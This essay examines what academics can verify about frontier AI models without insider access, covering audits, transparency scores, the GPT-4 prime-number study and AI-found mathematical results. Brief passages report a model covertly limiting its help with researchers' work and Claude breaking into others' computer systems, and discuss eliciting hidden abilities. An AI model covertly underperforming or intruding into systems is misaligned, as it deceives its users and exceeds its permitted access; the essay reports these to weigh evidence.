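Two readings fit most of these facts. The first is that the cost of compute has forced academics away from important questions. *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that the concentration of computing in a few laboratories shapes which questions researchers ask and which results they can reproduce. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) says groups without large clusters can study efficient methods, smaller models and applications, but warns that they may be unable to check or challenge claims about frontier systems.

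On the other reading, academics sensibly leave expensive engineering to companies and work on theory, evaluation and cheaper methods. Universities reward new ideas more than small product improvements, and academic papers tend to combine ideas in less usual ways. Working without large computers can also produce useful research. Allen and Taufer say academics turn shortages of computing into ideas that later work at scale. Gelles and colleagues cite OpenFold, whose makers retrained AlphaFold 2 and learned more about how it works, and another team that trained BERT on an academic budget. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws its conclusion from papers at leading language-processing conferences.

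AI companies study models as well as build them, which makes evaluation a less secure speciality for academics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared research on generative AI from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with research from six leading American universities. The companies published fewer papers but had more influence, especially in model alignment (making models behave as intended) and in testing and evaluation.

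Specialisation describes most academic AI research better than exclusion does. Most respondents to CSET's survey would hire people before buying chips, and the price of a frontier training run has not driven out researchers who work on robot navigation or medical images. Exclusion is the better description for a smaller set of questions, about how abilities arise during large training runs and which methods work only at that scale, because research on small models cannot fully answer them.

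Each academic who avoids questions that need large experiments may be choosing well, but the field can end up with too few people working on them. Companies could solve this problem by running those experiments and publishing the results. As they publish less, academics who specialise elsewhere have less to build on and fewer ways to notice when a company has got something wrong.

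## What can outsiders find out about a frontier model?

Outsiders can learn a lot about what a frontier model does, less about why it does it, and very little about how its developer made it. They can support some claims using only an account with the company and well-chosen questions, but for others they need the model's parameters, its training data or a large computing cluster. The table sorts six kinds of claim by the least access needed to support them.

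| Claim | Least access that can support it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does on given inputs | Black-box access to a version that stays fixed | Whether other inputs, or the next version, would give the same result |
| What it could do at best | To show that it can do something, black-box access. To argue that it can't, white-box access, including fine-tuning | Whether a better attempt would have succeeded |
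| Why it does it | White-box access | Whether the explanation holds in other cases |
| What its developer trained it on | The training data, or a reliable record of it | Whether the record is complete |
| How abilities change with scale | Several models of different sizes, trained in the same way | Whether the trend continues beyond the largest of them |
| What an unreleased model can do | For a single achievement, the finished work. For reliability, the model itself | How many attempts failed |

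### What developers withhold

API access was the most common form of release for notable models in 2025, accounting for 45 of the 95 that Stanford HAI counted. Unrestricted open weights came second. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and made it open source for only four, so at least 35 of those 80 were not API models. In 2020, notable models with open-source training code were about as common as those with unreleased code. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that industry teams release their code less often than academic teams do.

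Even without the compute for a frontier training run, university researchers could read the code for mistakes and try its methods on smaller models.

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on the information they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the number of people who use their products. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 40.69, which Stanford HAI reports as 40.

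These averages don't measure quite the same thing. Wan and colleagues rewrote the list of questions for 2025 and scored a different set of companies, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI among the newcomers. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that leaving out those three would raise the 2025 average to between 45 and 46, so they account for about 5 of the 17 points lost. The team also collected information differently. In 2024 each company had to submit a report on itself, and much of that year's improvement came from facts first revealed in those reports. In 2025 the team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral.

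Scores fell between 2024 and 2025 by 2 points at Amazon, 5 at Anthropic, 6 at Google, 14 at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. A change of 5 or 6 points means little when the questions are new. The falls at Meta and Mistral are harder to dismiss, although Mistral might have scored higher if it had prepared its own report. At least one developer, AI21 Labs, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

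Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the finished models, and the effects of that use. Companies that released their models' weights did not always disclose more about them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose leading models anyone can download, averaged only 30 points. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, which suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do.

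### Testing a model that can change

A black-box test can establish how a model responds to a particular set of questions, which is often what people need to know. A hospital, for example, can give a chatbot 500 typical cases and have doctors mark whether its advice is sound. But the result applies only to the version and settings that the hospital tested, and the company can change both.

Developers regularly fine-tune a model while still selling it under the same name. Some also offer snapshots, dated versions that stay fixed. In 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University noted in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* If researchers repeat a study after the company has withdrawn the snapshot it used, and they get a different result from the current version, they can't tell whether the first team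 made a mistake or the model changed.

Once a closed model no longer exists, no one can put new questions to it. Researchers can prepare for this by publishing every question and answer, so that others can at least re-examine the old results. They can also use open-weight models instead.

### The prime-number study

One of the best-known attempts to track such changes had an instructive flaw. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. One test had 500 questions, each asking whether a given number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent.

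The fall attracted far more attention than the rise. Fortune put it in a headline, rounding the figures to 98 and 2 per cent (Confino, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem*, 2023). Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which the company denied, and the study seemed to confirm their suspicion.

But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent without doing any arithmetic, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore gave the same snapshots 500 composite (non-prime) numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes greater than 30, so that a model could not find the answer by a shortcut such as looking at the last digit.

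The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. A simplified calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the March version answers "prime" 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent of the time, whatever the number. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, they would score:

- March: (97.6 + 2.4) ÷ 2 = 50 per cent
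- June: (2.4 + 97.6) ÷ 2 = 50 per cent

Both versions would do as well as a coin toss. Their written answers also suggested this. When asked about 19,997, the March version listed the possible divisors and said that none worked, without dividing by any. The June version usually showed no working, and its answers averaged 3.8 characters, compared with 821 in March.

In a later version of the study, which added composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, a drop of 33 percentage points instead of the original 95. The choice of composites may explain the remaining drop, since a number ending in 5 is much easier to reject as a prime than the product of two large primes.

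The study's programming test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and those marks alone were enough to stop it running. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct. Their broader conclusion, that a model sold under one name can change a great deal in three months, still holds despite both criticisms. Software that relied on GPT-4 returning plain code would have stopped working.

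Narayanan and Kapoor say the mistake was to confuse capability with behaviour. A model may have an ability but not show it in response to a particular prompt, and fine-tuning changes behaviour much more easily than it removes abilities. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence of lost ability, and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the abilities out. This does not show that GPT-4 had lost nothing. On prime numbers, their own results suggest that neither version had much ability in the first place.

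Narayanan and Kapoor found the error without special access. They used the snapshots that OpenAI offered to any developer, along with the questions and model answers that Chen and colleagues had published, and only had to notice that the test contained no composite numbers. But they could not find out why the default answer had flipped. They suggested that one version might have been fine-tuned on more questions about primes and the other on more about composites, but only OpenAI could check this.

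### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

An audit is a structured evaluation that outsiders can use to judge a system's risks. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need access to the inside of the model and to information about how its developer built it. They call the second kind "outside-the-box" access, and it includes the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

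Their main argument concerns what a limited number of questions can prove. However many harmless answers an auditor collects, they can't show that the model will never give a harmful one. If an auditor draws 3,000 questions at random and sees no failure, a standard calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate for such questions is below one in 1,000:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A service that answers 100 million such questions a day could still fail almost 100,000 times a day. The calculation also applies only to questions like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover rare kinds of questions that the auditor never thought to ask.

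Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't solve the problem, because a language model's explanations often don't match how it produced the answer.

One worry is that a chatbot tailors its answers to please the user. With black-box access, an auditor can ask the same question posing as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the replies. A difference shows that the stated politics affected the answer, at least in that case. If the replies match, another question might still produce a difference. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier can't, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, in which case it can't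 be tailoring its answers to them.

A classifier's failure is stronger evidence than many matching replies, but it isn't proof, since a better classifier might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues accept that the methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are imperfect, and that nobody has managed to apply the most thorough ones to large models. So white-box access gives an auditor better evidence about why a model behaves as it does, but may not fully explain the behavior.

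Fine-tuning helps outsiders find out the most a model can do. A developer may have trained a model not to display an ability without removing it, and a small amount of further training can make the model display it again. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model is therefore less likely to conclude wrongly that the ability is missing.

What outsiders can find out depends on effort and money as well as access. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes a 2026 experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. A researcher asked it to improve on the best known attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard of its kind. The model first replied that further progress was impossible. After the researcher encouraged it to look for new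 ideas, it worked for three days with only three further substantive prompts and found an attack 200 to 800 times better than the previous best. The run cost about $100,000 in API fees. A tester who accepted the first answer, or who had only a few thousand dollars, would have concluded that the model couldn't improve on the known attacks.

Some have argued that testing from outside is good enough, or even better. Casper and colleagues report that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, because the code that runs a neural network reveals little about what the network has learned. But Google's argument doesn't extend to the network's parameters, which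 hold that knowledge.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), published nine months after Casper and colleagues' paper, makes a better case for black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Auditors can use the same methods on models of any design and try situations that have not yet arisen in practice, with less risk than deeper access would bring. The results also reflect how the system behaves in use, provided the auditor gets the same version and settings as the public. A company can promise this, but an outsider can't easily confirm it.

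The two positions are closer than they look, since Casper and colleagues don't deny that black-box tests are useful, and their critics' argument doesn't settle when an audit needs more access. That depends largely on the claim the audit has to support. An auditor can check a recruitment system for sex bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and counting how often the scores differ. But to support a claim that a model has no dangerous ability in biology, the auditor needs a good reason to believe that a more determined attempt to elicit that ability would also have failed, and black-box access rarely provides one.

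### What was in the training data?

A model's answers reveal only parts of its training data. If a model can reproduce several paragraphs of an obscure book word for word, the book was almost certainly in the data. But a model may fail to reproduce a book that was in the data, because models don't memorise everything they are trained on.

Researchers can find out much more when they have the data itself. Casper and colleagues cite two teams who examined widely used datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They could do this only because the datasets were public. Knowing how a company collected its data can also help auditors decide what to test. For instance, if the people who rated a model's answers all came from one country, an auditor would have reason to test how well the model serves people elsewhere.

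The missing information also weakens ordinary black-box tests, because the training data may have contained the questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used.

Outsiders can get round this by using new questions. For their programming test, Chen and colleagues used the 50 newest "easy" problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, so they could not be in training data collected before then. This works only if the tester knows when the training data ends, and the company is usually the only source for that date. Each question also works only once, because after it is published it can end up in the next model's training data.

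### How do abilities change with scale?

To isolate the effect of scale, researchers need several models that differ only in size, like OpenAI's eight versions of GPT-3. The Pythia and Olmicro models give academics a similar series, but the largest of them are tiny compared with frontier models. Outsiders can also compare finished models from different companies, as Mertens and colleagues did. But those models differ in data and methods as well as size, so a trend across them is only weak evidence of what scale does.

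The choice of test can also create a false impression. Some researchers have reported that abilities emerge suddenly once models reach a certain size. Casper and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and others showing that black-box tests can mislead people about this. Suppose a test asks for sums with five-digit answers and gives no credit for an answer with a wrong digit. A small model gets each digit right half the time, and a larger one 90 per cent of the time. If errors in different digits are independent, their scores will be:

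- small model: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent
- larger model: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

Accuracy on each digit has less than doubled, but the test score has risen 19-fold. A tester could avoid this illusion by marking each digit separately or, with grey-box access, by checking the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

Better marking costs nothing and would improve many studies of scale, but it can't replace the larger models that universities lack. A university that wants to know what another tenfold increase in compute would do has to train the larger model, persuade a company to share its results, or extrapolate from smaller models.

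### Checking the work of unreleased models

Even paying customers cannot use some models, but outsiders may still be able to judge what those models have produced. In 2026, two computer scientists did this for one of the most important recent results in their field.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives faster methods for two classic problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. The new methods lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. They disprove the hypotheses that neither exponent could be lowered, which researchers had adopted after decades without a substantial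 improvement and had used to argue that many other problems were hard too. The result's importance is theoretical, because for a million numbers the new 3SUM exponent would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, even ignoring the method's overheads.

An internal Anthropic research model discovered the central algorithm. An employee investigating open problems in the theory of cryptography had asked the model to verify and improve constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast way to solve the problem. It produced 16 million tokens of output in that session, with no human input.

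Anthropic gave the algorithm to Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT in September 2026, under a confidentiality agreement. It offered them payment and access to the public version of Claude, but not to the internal model, which they did not need. They worked through the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, and replaced one of the model's steps with methods that other researchers had already published. They also developed a version that answers queries one at a time, and used it to refute three further conjectures. They had already tried similar approaches with a different algebraic identity and failed, which prepared them to understand why this one succeeded.

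Anyone with a suitable computer can now check the result without Anthropic's help. After Alman and Vassilevska Williams finished the paper, the company used an internal model to translate the main results into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The Lean files are public.

The proof shows that the model produced at least one excellent idea, but not how often it does so. The employee was investigating several open problems, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe only the session that led to this result. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of a major discovery in each session, a company that ran 3,000 sessions would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one discovery to announce, by the same arithmetic as for the auditor's 3,000 questions. Outsiders would see a correct proof whether the model usually succeeds or fails 999 times in 1,000. To tell the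 difference, they would need a record of every attempt or a chance to test the model on problems they chose themselves.

The account of how the model made the discovery also comes from Anthropic. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could test every line of the algorithm, but their paper offers no independent way to confirm that nobody helped the model during the session. Cryptographers can likewise check the attacks from the Mythos experiments, but they have to rely on Anthropic for the number of prompts and for the cost, duration and human role that The Decoder reports.

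Another unreleased Claude model proved Valiant's conjecture, a central problem about the limits of calculation that had been open since 1979. The conjecture is about the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The model proved that no method using only additions and multiplications can efficiently compute the permanent of large tables. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic published the Lean files and also checked the proof with a second, independently written checker. Lean verifies that the proof establishes the statement in the files. Human readers still have to judge whether that statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, which they can do without access to the model if they know the mathematics.

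Outsiders can sometimes check an answer without being able to tell who found it. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample that settled an 87-year-old mathematical problem. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the OpenAI researcher Aaron Lou then said that an internal version of the company's Codex model had found essentially the same counterexample on its own. Any mathematician can verify the counterexample, but nobody outside OpenAI can verify Lou's statement from it, because by the time he made it anyone could have copied the counterexample.

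Outsiders can check much less of most work inside a company than they can of a proof. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes how Anthropic's engineers spent two weeks that August speeding up the Claude website and desktop app with an internal research model. The model found the causes of delays and wrote the fixes, and the engineers approved every change. The engineers say none of the changes caused an incident that affected customers. Anyone who had timed the site in July could confirm that it had become faster, but users could not see how many of the model's proposed changes the engineers had rejected.

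## Does lack of access make academics less credible judges?

Lack of access makes academics less credible judges of some claims about frontier models, such as whether a model has a dangerous ability that ordinary tests miss. For other claims it hardly matters. The general argument against academics has three premises:

1. To judge a frontier model reliably, a person needs evidence that only its builders have, or people to whom the builders have given special access.
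2. Most academics do not have that evidence.
3. A person without the necessary evidence deserves less weight than a person who has it.

If all three are true, academics have less standing than company researchers on frontier models, meaning that their judgement deserves less weight. The weak point is the phrase "judge a frontier model", which covers many different tasks.

### Which judgements need special access?

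Explaining why a model gave an answer, or arguing that it lacks an ability, requires special access, but anyone with an account can show that a model does something it shouldn't. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, an opinion article published in The American Conservative in August 2026, says that researchers discovered that Anthropic's Fable 5 model was covertly limiting its help with their work, and that the company then made the limits visible. The article attacks Anthropic's policies, so its account of the company's motives needs caution. Still, people can make such a discovery just by using a model and noticing that its help has got worse.

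Some criticisms of AI companies need no access to a model. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the signers included the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They complained, among other things, that in February Anthropic had removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Anyone can check this by comparing the two versions of the policy.

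Whether the change made the world less safe is a harder question. It depends on how rival companies would have behaved if Anthropic had paused, which academics could not learn from a model's parameters. Hart won his Nobel prize for work on contracts, and may know more than an engineer about when organisations keep burdensome promises.

The same statement criticises Anthropic for pursuing AI that improves itself, and outsiders are at a real disadvantage on this subject. Mint reports that Claude accounted for more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. An academic cannot check that figure or find out how much of the code mattered.

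### Who actually has the evidence?

Most academics lack inside evidence about frontier models, but so do most people in industry. An engineer at OpenAI cannot inspect Claude's parameters, and one at Anthropic cannot inspect GPT-5's. They know from experience how such models are trained, which helps them guess what a rival has done, but they are still outsiders when it comes to the details of its models.

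Some people in universities have worked inside AI companies. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team before becoming a fellow at a research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Developers have also sometimes given academics access to their models. Besiroglu and colleagues cite GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B, which both had access programmes for researchers in universities, government and civil society.

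A person's employer is therefore only a rough guide to what they have seen. Inside knowledge also goes out of date, because someone who left a company two years ago knows how an older generation of models worked.

### Does a good judge need to have built the thing?

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. In one example, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

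The example supports the premise that evidence matters, but the speaker only needed to look at the cars, not to have built them. Even a blindfolded person could report that a car had squealing brakes. Similarly, an academic with API access can't see a model's parameters but can read its answers.

For Goldman, an expert is someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. A weaker kind of expert knows the existing evidence and what the leading researchers make of it, but may be wrong about the main questions. When companies keep their results private, academics see only part of the evidence, so it is difficult for those who read widely to be experts even in this weaker sense.

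Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts:

- the arguments each gives, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of their competence, including formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson who can't follow a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Secrecy interferes with this test. A company researcher might truthfully say that confidential results refute a critic, but the audience can't tell whether this is a bluff. The critic may appear to lose the debate because the researcher has better evidence, or to win because the researcher isn't allowed to reveal it.

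*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), offers a different way to think about judges who are not builders. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise can't do it but know enough to discuss it usefully with those who do. Collins spent years studying physicists searching for gravitational waves. According to a book review in *American Scientist*, he learned to discuss the subject well enough to pass as an expert, although he could neither run the experiments nor work through the mathematics.

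Few professors have contributory expertise in training frontier models, but many have interactional expertise in it. Many also have contributory expertise in another field that a good judge needs, such as statistics, computer security or medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor did not need to know how to train GPT-4 to see that a test containing only prime numbers could not measure whether the model recognised primes.

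Collins and Evans also describe "referred expertise", which is experience of working in a related field. The managers of a large physics project can't do all the jobs they oversee, but they have contributed to some other science and know what such work involves. A professor who has trained a seven-billion-parameter model has referred expertise about frontier training runs. This expertise is less useful where large runs behave differently from small ones, and those are often the cases in dispute.

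Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that Collins's idea of interactional expertise puts activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. This is a problem for AI because a professor who has read every paper and a journalist who has interviewed fifty engineers may sound equally fluent. Fluency lets a person ask good questions and follow the answers, but it does not make that person's own conclusions reliable.

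Collins and Evans think that the people who do a highly specialised science are normally its best judges. In art, they think critics may be better judges than artists, because a work of art exists for people to experience. A frontier model has something in common with both. Training one is a specialised science, so its builders are better placed to explain how training works. But its answers are for people to use, and a doctor can often judge a model's medical advice better than the engineer who trained the model.

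One of their main examples supports listening to such users. The Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where local sheep farmers knew how the animals behaved and how rainwater moved across the land. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but Collins and Evans count them as contributory experts, in some respects better ones than the scientists. The scientists could have used the farmers' knowledge by learning to understand them, without the farmers having to learn radiation science.

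The same reasoning limits how much academic status should count. Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no special authority outside their specialism and should be treated there as ordinary citizens. Glashow's Nobel prize in physics therefore adds little weight to his opinion of Anthropic.

### What the example of drug regulators shows

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assess medicines they did not develop. A company that wants approval has to give them its trial results, and they can analyse the data themselves instead of trusting the company's summary. They need training in medicine and statistics to do this, but not facilities for making drugs. The FDA can also inspect trial sites and refuse to let the drug on to the market.

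Goldman cites a study that shows why independent analysis is worth having. It compared published reports on new cancer drugs by who funded the research. Reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those sponsored by drug companies. The difference may reflect bias, or companies may have abandoned weak drugs before paying for such a study. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from the conclusions alone, but would have a much better chance with the underlying data.

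The comparison with drug regulators suggests that judging a product depends more on seeing the data about it than on having built it, which weakens the claim that only builders can judge frontier models. It gives less support to academics as they are now, because a professor has neither the regulator's data nor its legal power to demand more. A doctor without trial data can notice that several patients became ill after taking a drug, but cannot tell how common the illness is among people who take it or whether the drug caused it. An academic who finds a fault in a closed model is often in a similar position.

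AI is also harder to regulate in this way than medicine. A medicine's active ingredient stays the same after approval, while a developer can keep fine-tuning a model after releasing it. Medical researchers largely agree on how to run a trial, but AI researchers still disagree about how to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Until they agree, even a regulator with full access might not know which data to ask for. People who have trained frontier models would be valuable advisers on this, even if they were not the final judges.

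### What company and university researchers think of each other

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a clear difference between AI researchers in companies and those in universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, they interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI would soon take over AI research, and whether that could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so in the past. Nine were academics, five of them doctoral students. The other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

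Most frontier company staff saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while the academics were more divided and several expected major obstacles. All the company staff took the scenarios seriously and said they regularly discussed them at work, but academics had often given them little thought. One company researcher found it ironic that academics seemed "less clued in" than much of the general public.

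Academics described their scepticism as part of their culture. Field and colleagues connect it with decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and with peer review, which rewards criticism. A professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". The professor was describing the habit more than defending it, though doubt would have served people well through much of AI's history. A doctoral student said that raising the subject in academic circles could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

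A former company researcher attributed the difference to experience, saying that people inside the companies had watched the models improve and had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. This appeals to track record, which may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse. Only a specialist can predict one a century ahead, but anybody can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Forecasts about AI can eventually be checked in the same way. To compare the two groups fairly, someone would have to collect the predictions of both, including the failed ones, and nobody in the interviews offered such a record.

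The difference may also have causes other than access. Several company researchers pointed out that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for frontier companies. If so, company staff would expect fast progress even if they learned nothing new after arriving. More sceptical participants said companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because they depend on investors.

Views also varied within each group. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one frontier company researcher expected change to be gradual rather than explosive. Seventeen of the 25 participants described a similar route, in which AI would first become very good at programming and then take on more of the research. The reported share of Anthropic's code that Claude now writes fits that expectation, but it doesn't settle whether explosive change will follow.

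The sample is too small and unusual to show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. The academics they interviewed had probably thought more about the question than most of their colleagues. Only one person identified the themes in the transcripts, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many people hold each view.

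It also suggests that the gap in evidence will grow. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally, while a fifth expected a public release. Academics may soon have to judge such models without being able to use them.

### When does agreement among experts count?

Goldman shows that counting the experts on each side can settle the disagreement only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert accepts a claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. The expert's agreement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 50 to 80 per cent.

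The effect of a second expert, B, depends on how B responds to the first, A:

combined strength = A's ratio × B's ratio in cases where A already agrees

If B is equally reliable and works independently, the combined strength is 4 × 4, or 16, and the listener's confidence should rise to about 94 per cent. If B repeats whatever A believes, B is as likely to agree when A is wrong as when A is right. B's ratio is then 1, so the combined strength stays at 4 and confidence should stay at 80 per cent, no matter how many others also repeat A's belief.

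On both sides of the AI debate, agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. If companies mainly hire people who already expect rapid progress, agreement among their staff partly reflects recruitment. If academics criticise by habit, or all rely on the same published tests, their agreement is also weaker evidence. The view of someone who changed sides after seeing new evidence, such as a sceptic who joined a company and was persuaded, is more informative. The four former company researchers in the interviews had mixed views on how clear the path was, so leaving a company was not tied to one opinion.

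A layperson will have trouble working out how independent a group of experts is, because seeing which of them rely on the same data takes some knowledge of the field.

### Weighing access against independence

Academics may have less evidence but more freedom to report what they find. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that critics need to work independently of organisations that have invested heavily in a technology. They cite a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models. A co-author who worked at Google reportedly lost her job because of the paper, whereas a tenured professor would have been harder to remove.

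Besiroglu and colleagues also expect academics to be more willing to publish a model's limitations, since a company may fear for its reputation or trade secrets. Indirect evidence comes from 565 NeurIPS conference papers, where teams made up only of company researchers were about 32 per cent less likely than purely academic teams to release their code. Withholding code makes faults harder for others to find, even if the company isn't trying to hide them.

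Companies have reasons to look for faults too, because a better model is worth more. They can also watch how a system behaves with large numbers of real users. Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that companies' incentives to find faults are strong enough. Customers and regulators often don't understand the risks, some harms fall on society instead of the company, and being first to market can be worth more than another round of tests.

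An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between access and independence. Suppose an insider finds 90 per cent of serious flaws but makes only half of those public, while an academic finds 40 per cent and makes them all public. Both also raise some false alarms. A listener initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular model has a serious flaw.

| | Insider | Academic |
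|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a flaw that exists | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of reporting it once found | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of a report if there is a flaw | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of a report if there is no flaw | 2% | 5% |
| Listener's suspicion after a report | 96% | 89% |
| Listener's suspicion after silence | 36% | 39% |

The last row compares how likely silence is with and without a flaw:

- Insider: 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.98) ≈ 36 per cent
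- Academic: 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39 per cent

The insider is more than twice as good as the academic at finding flaws, but the insider's silence is hardly more reassuring, because the insider does not report every flaw found. If the insider did, silence would lower the suspicion to 9 per cent. If the insider reported fewer than about 42 per cent of the flaws found, the academic's silence would be more reassuring.

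Listening to both the academic and the company is better than choosing between them. If they work independently and neither reports a flaw, the suspicion of a flaw falls to about 26 per cent. If the academic has only read the company's test results, the academic's silence adds little or nothing, just as a follower's agreement adds little or nothing. Better access would also help. If the academic could find 80 per cent of flaws and still reported every one found, the academic's silence alone could lower the suspicion to 17 per cent.

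Nobody knows the real rates, and it is generous to assume that academics report every flaw they find. Some academics depend on company grants or hope for a company job. The doctoral student who feared looking like a crackpot had a non-financial reason to keep quiet. If the academic in the example reported only 70 per cent of the flaws found, the academic's silence would leave the suspicion at 43 per cent.

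Insiders can also misread good evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces the critic Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company's conduct. According to one, Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had broken into other people's computer systems. The company blamed a faulty set-up, not the model's goals, and later backed away from that explanation. This is a second-hand account from a critic, but if accurate, the organisation with the best access gave an explanation it could not fully defend.

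### Does building frontier models earn a developer a hearing?

Some developers who worry about the dangers of AI argue that they have to build frontier models in order to study them and to have their warnings taken seriously. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety research needs large models:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
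- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue with each other to help a person judge an answer.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence.

The last reason connects knowledge with influence. Anthropic wrote that if AI safety proves unsolvable, its role would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". The company also admitted that its work on AI development might have biased it toward expecting rapid progress.

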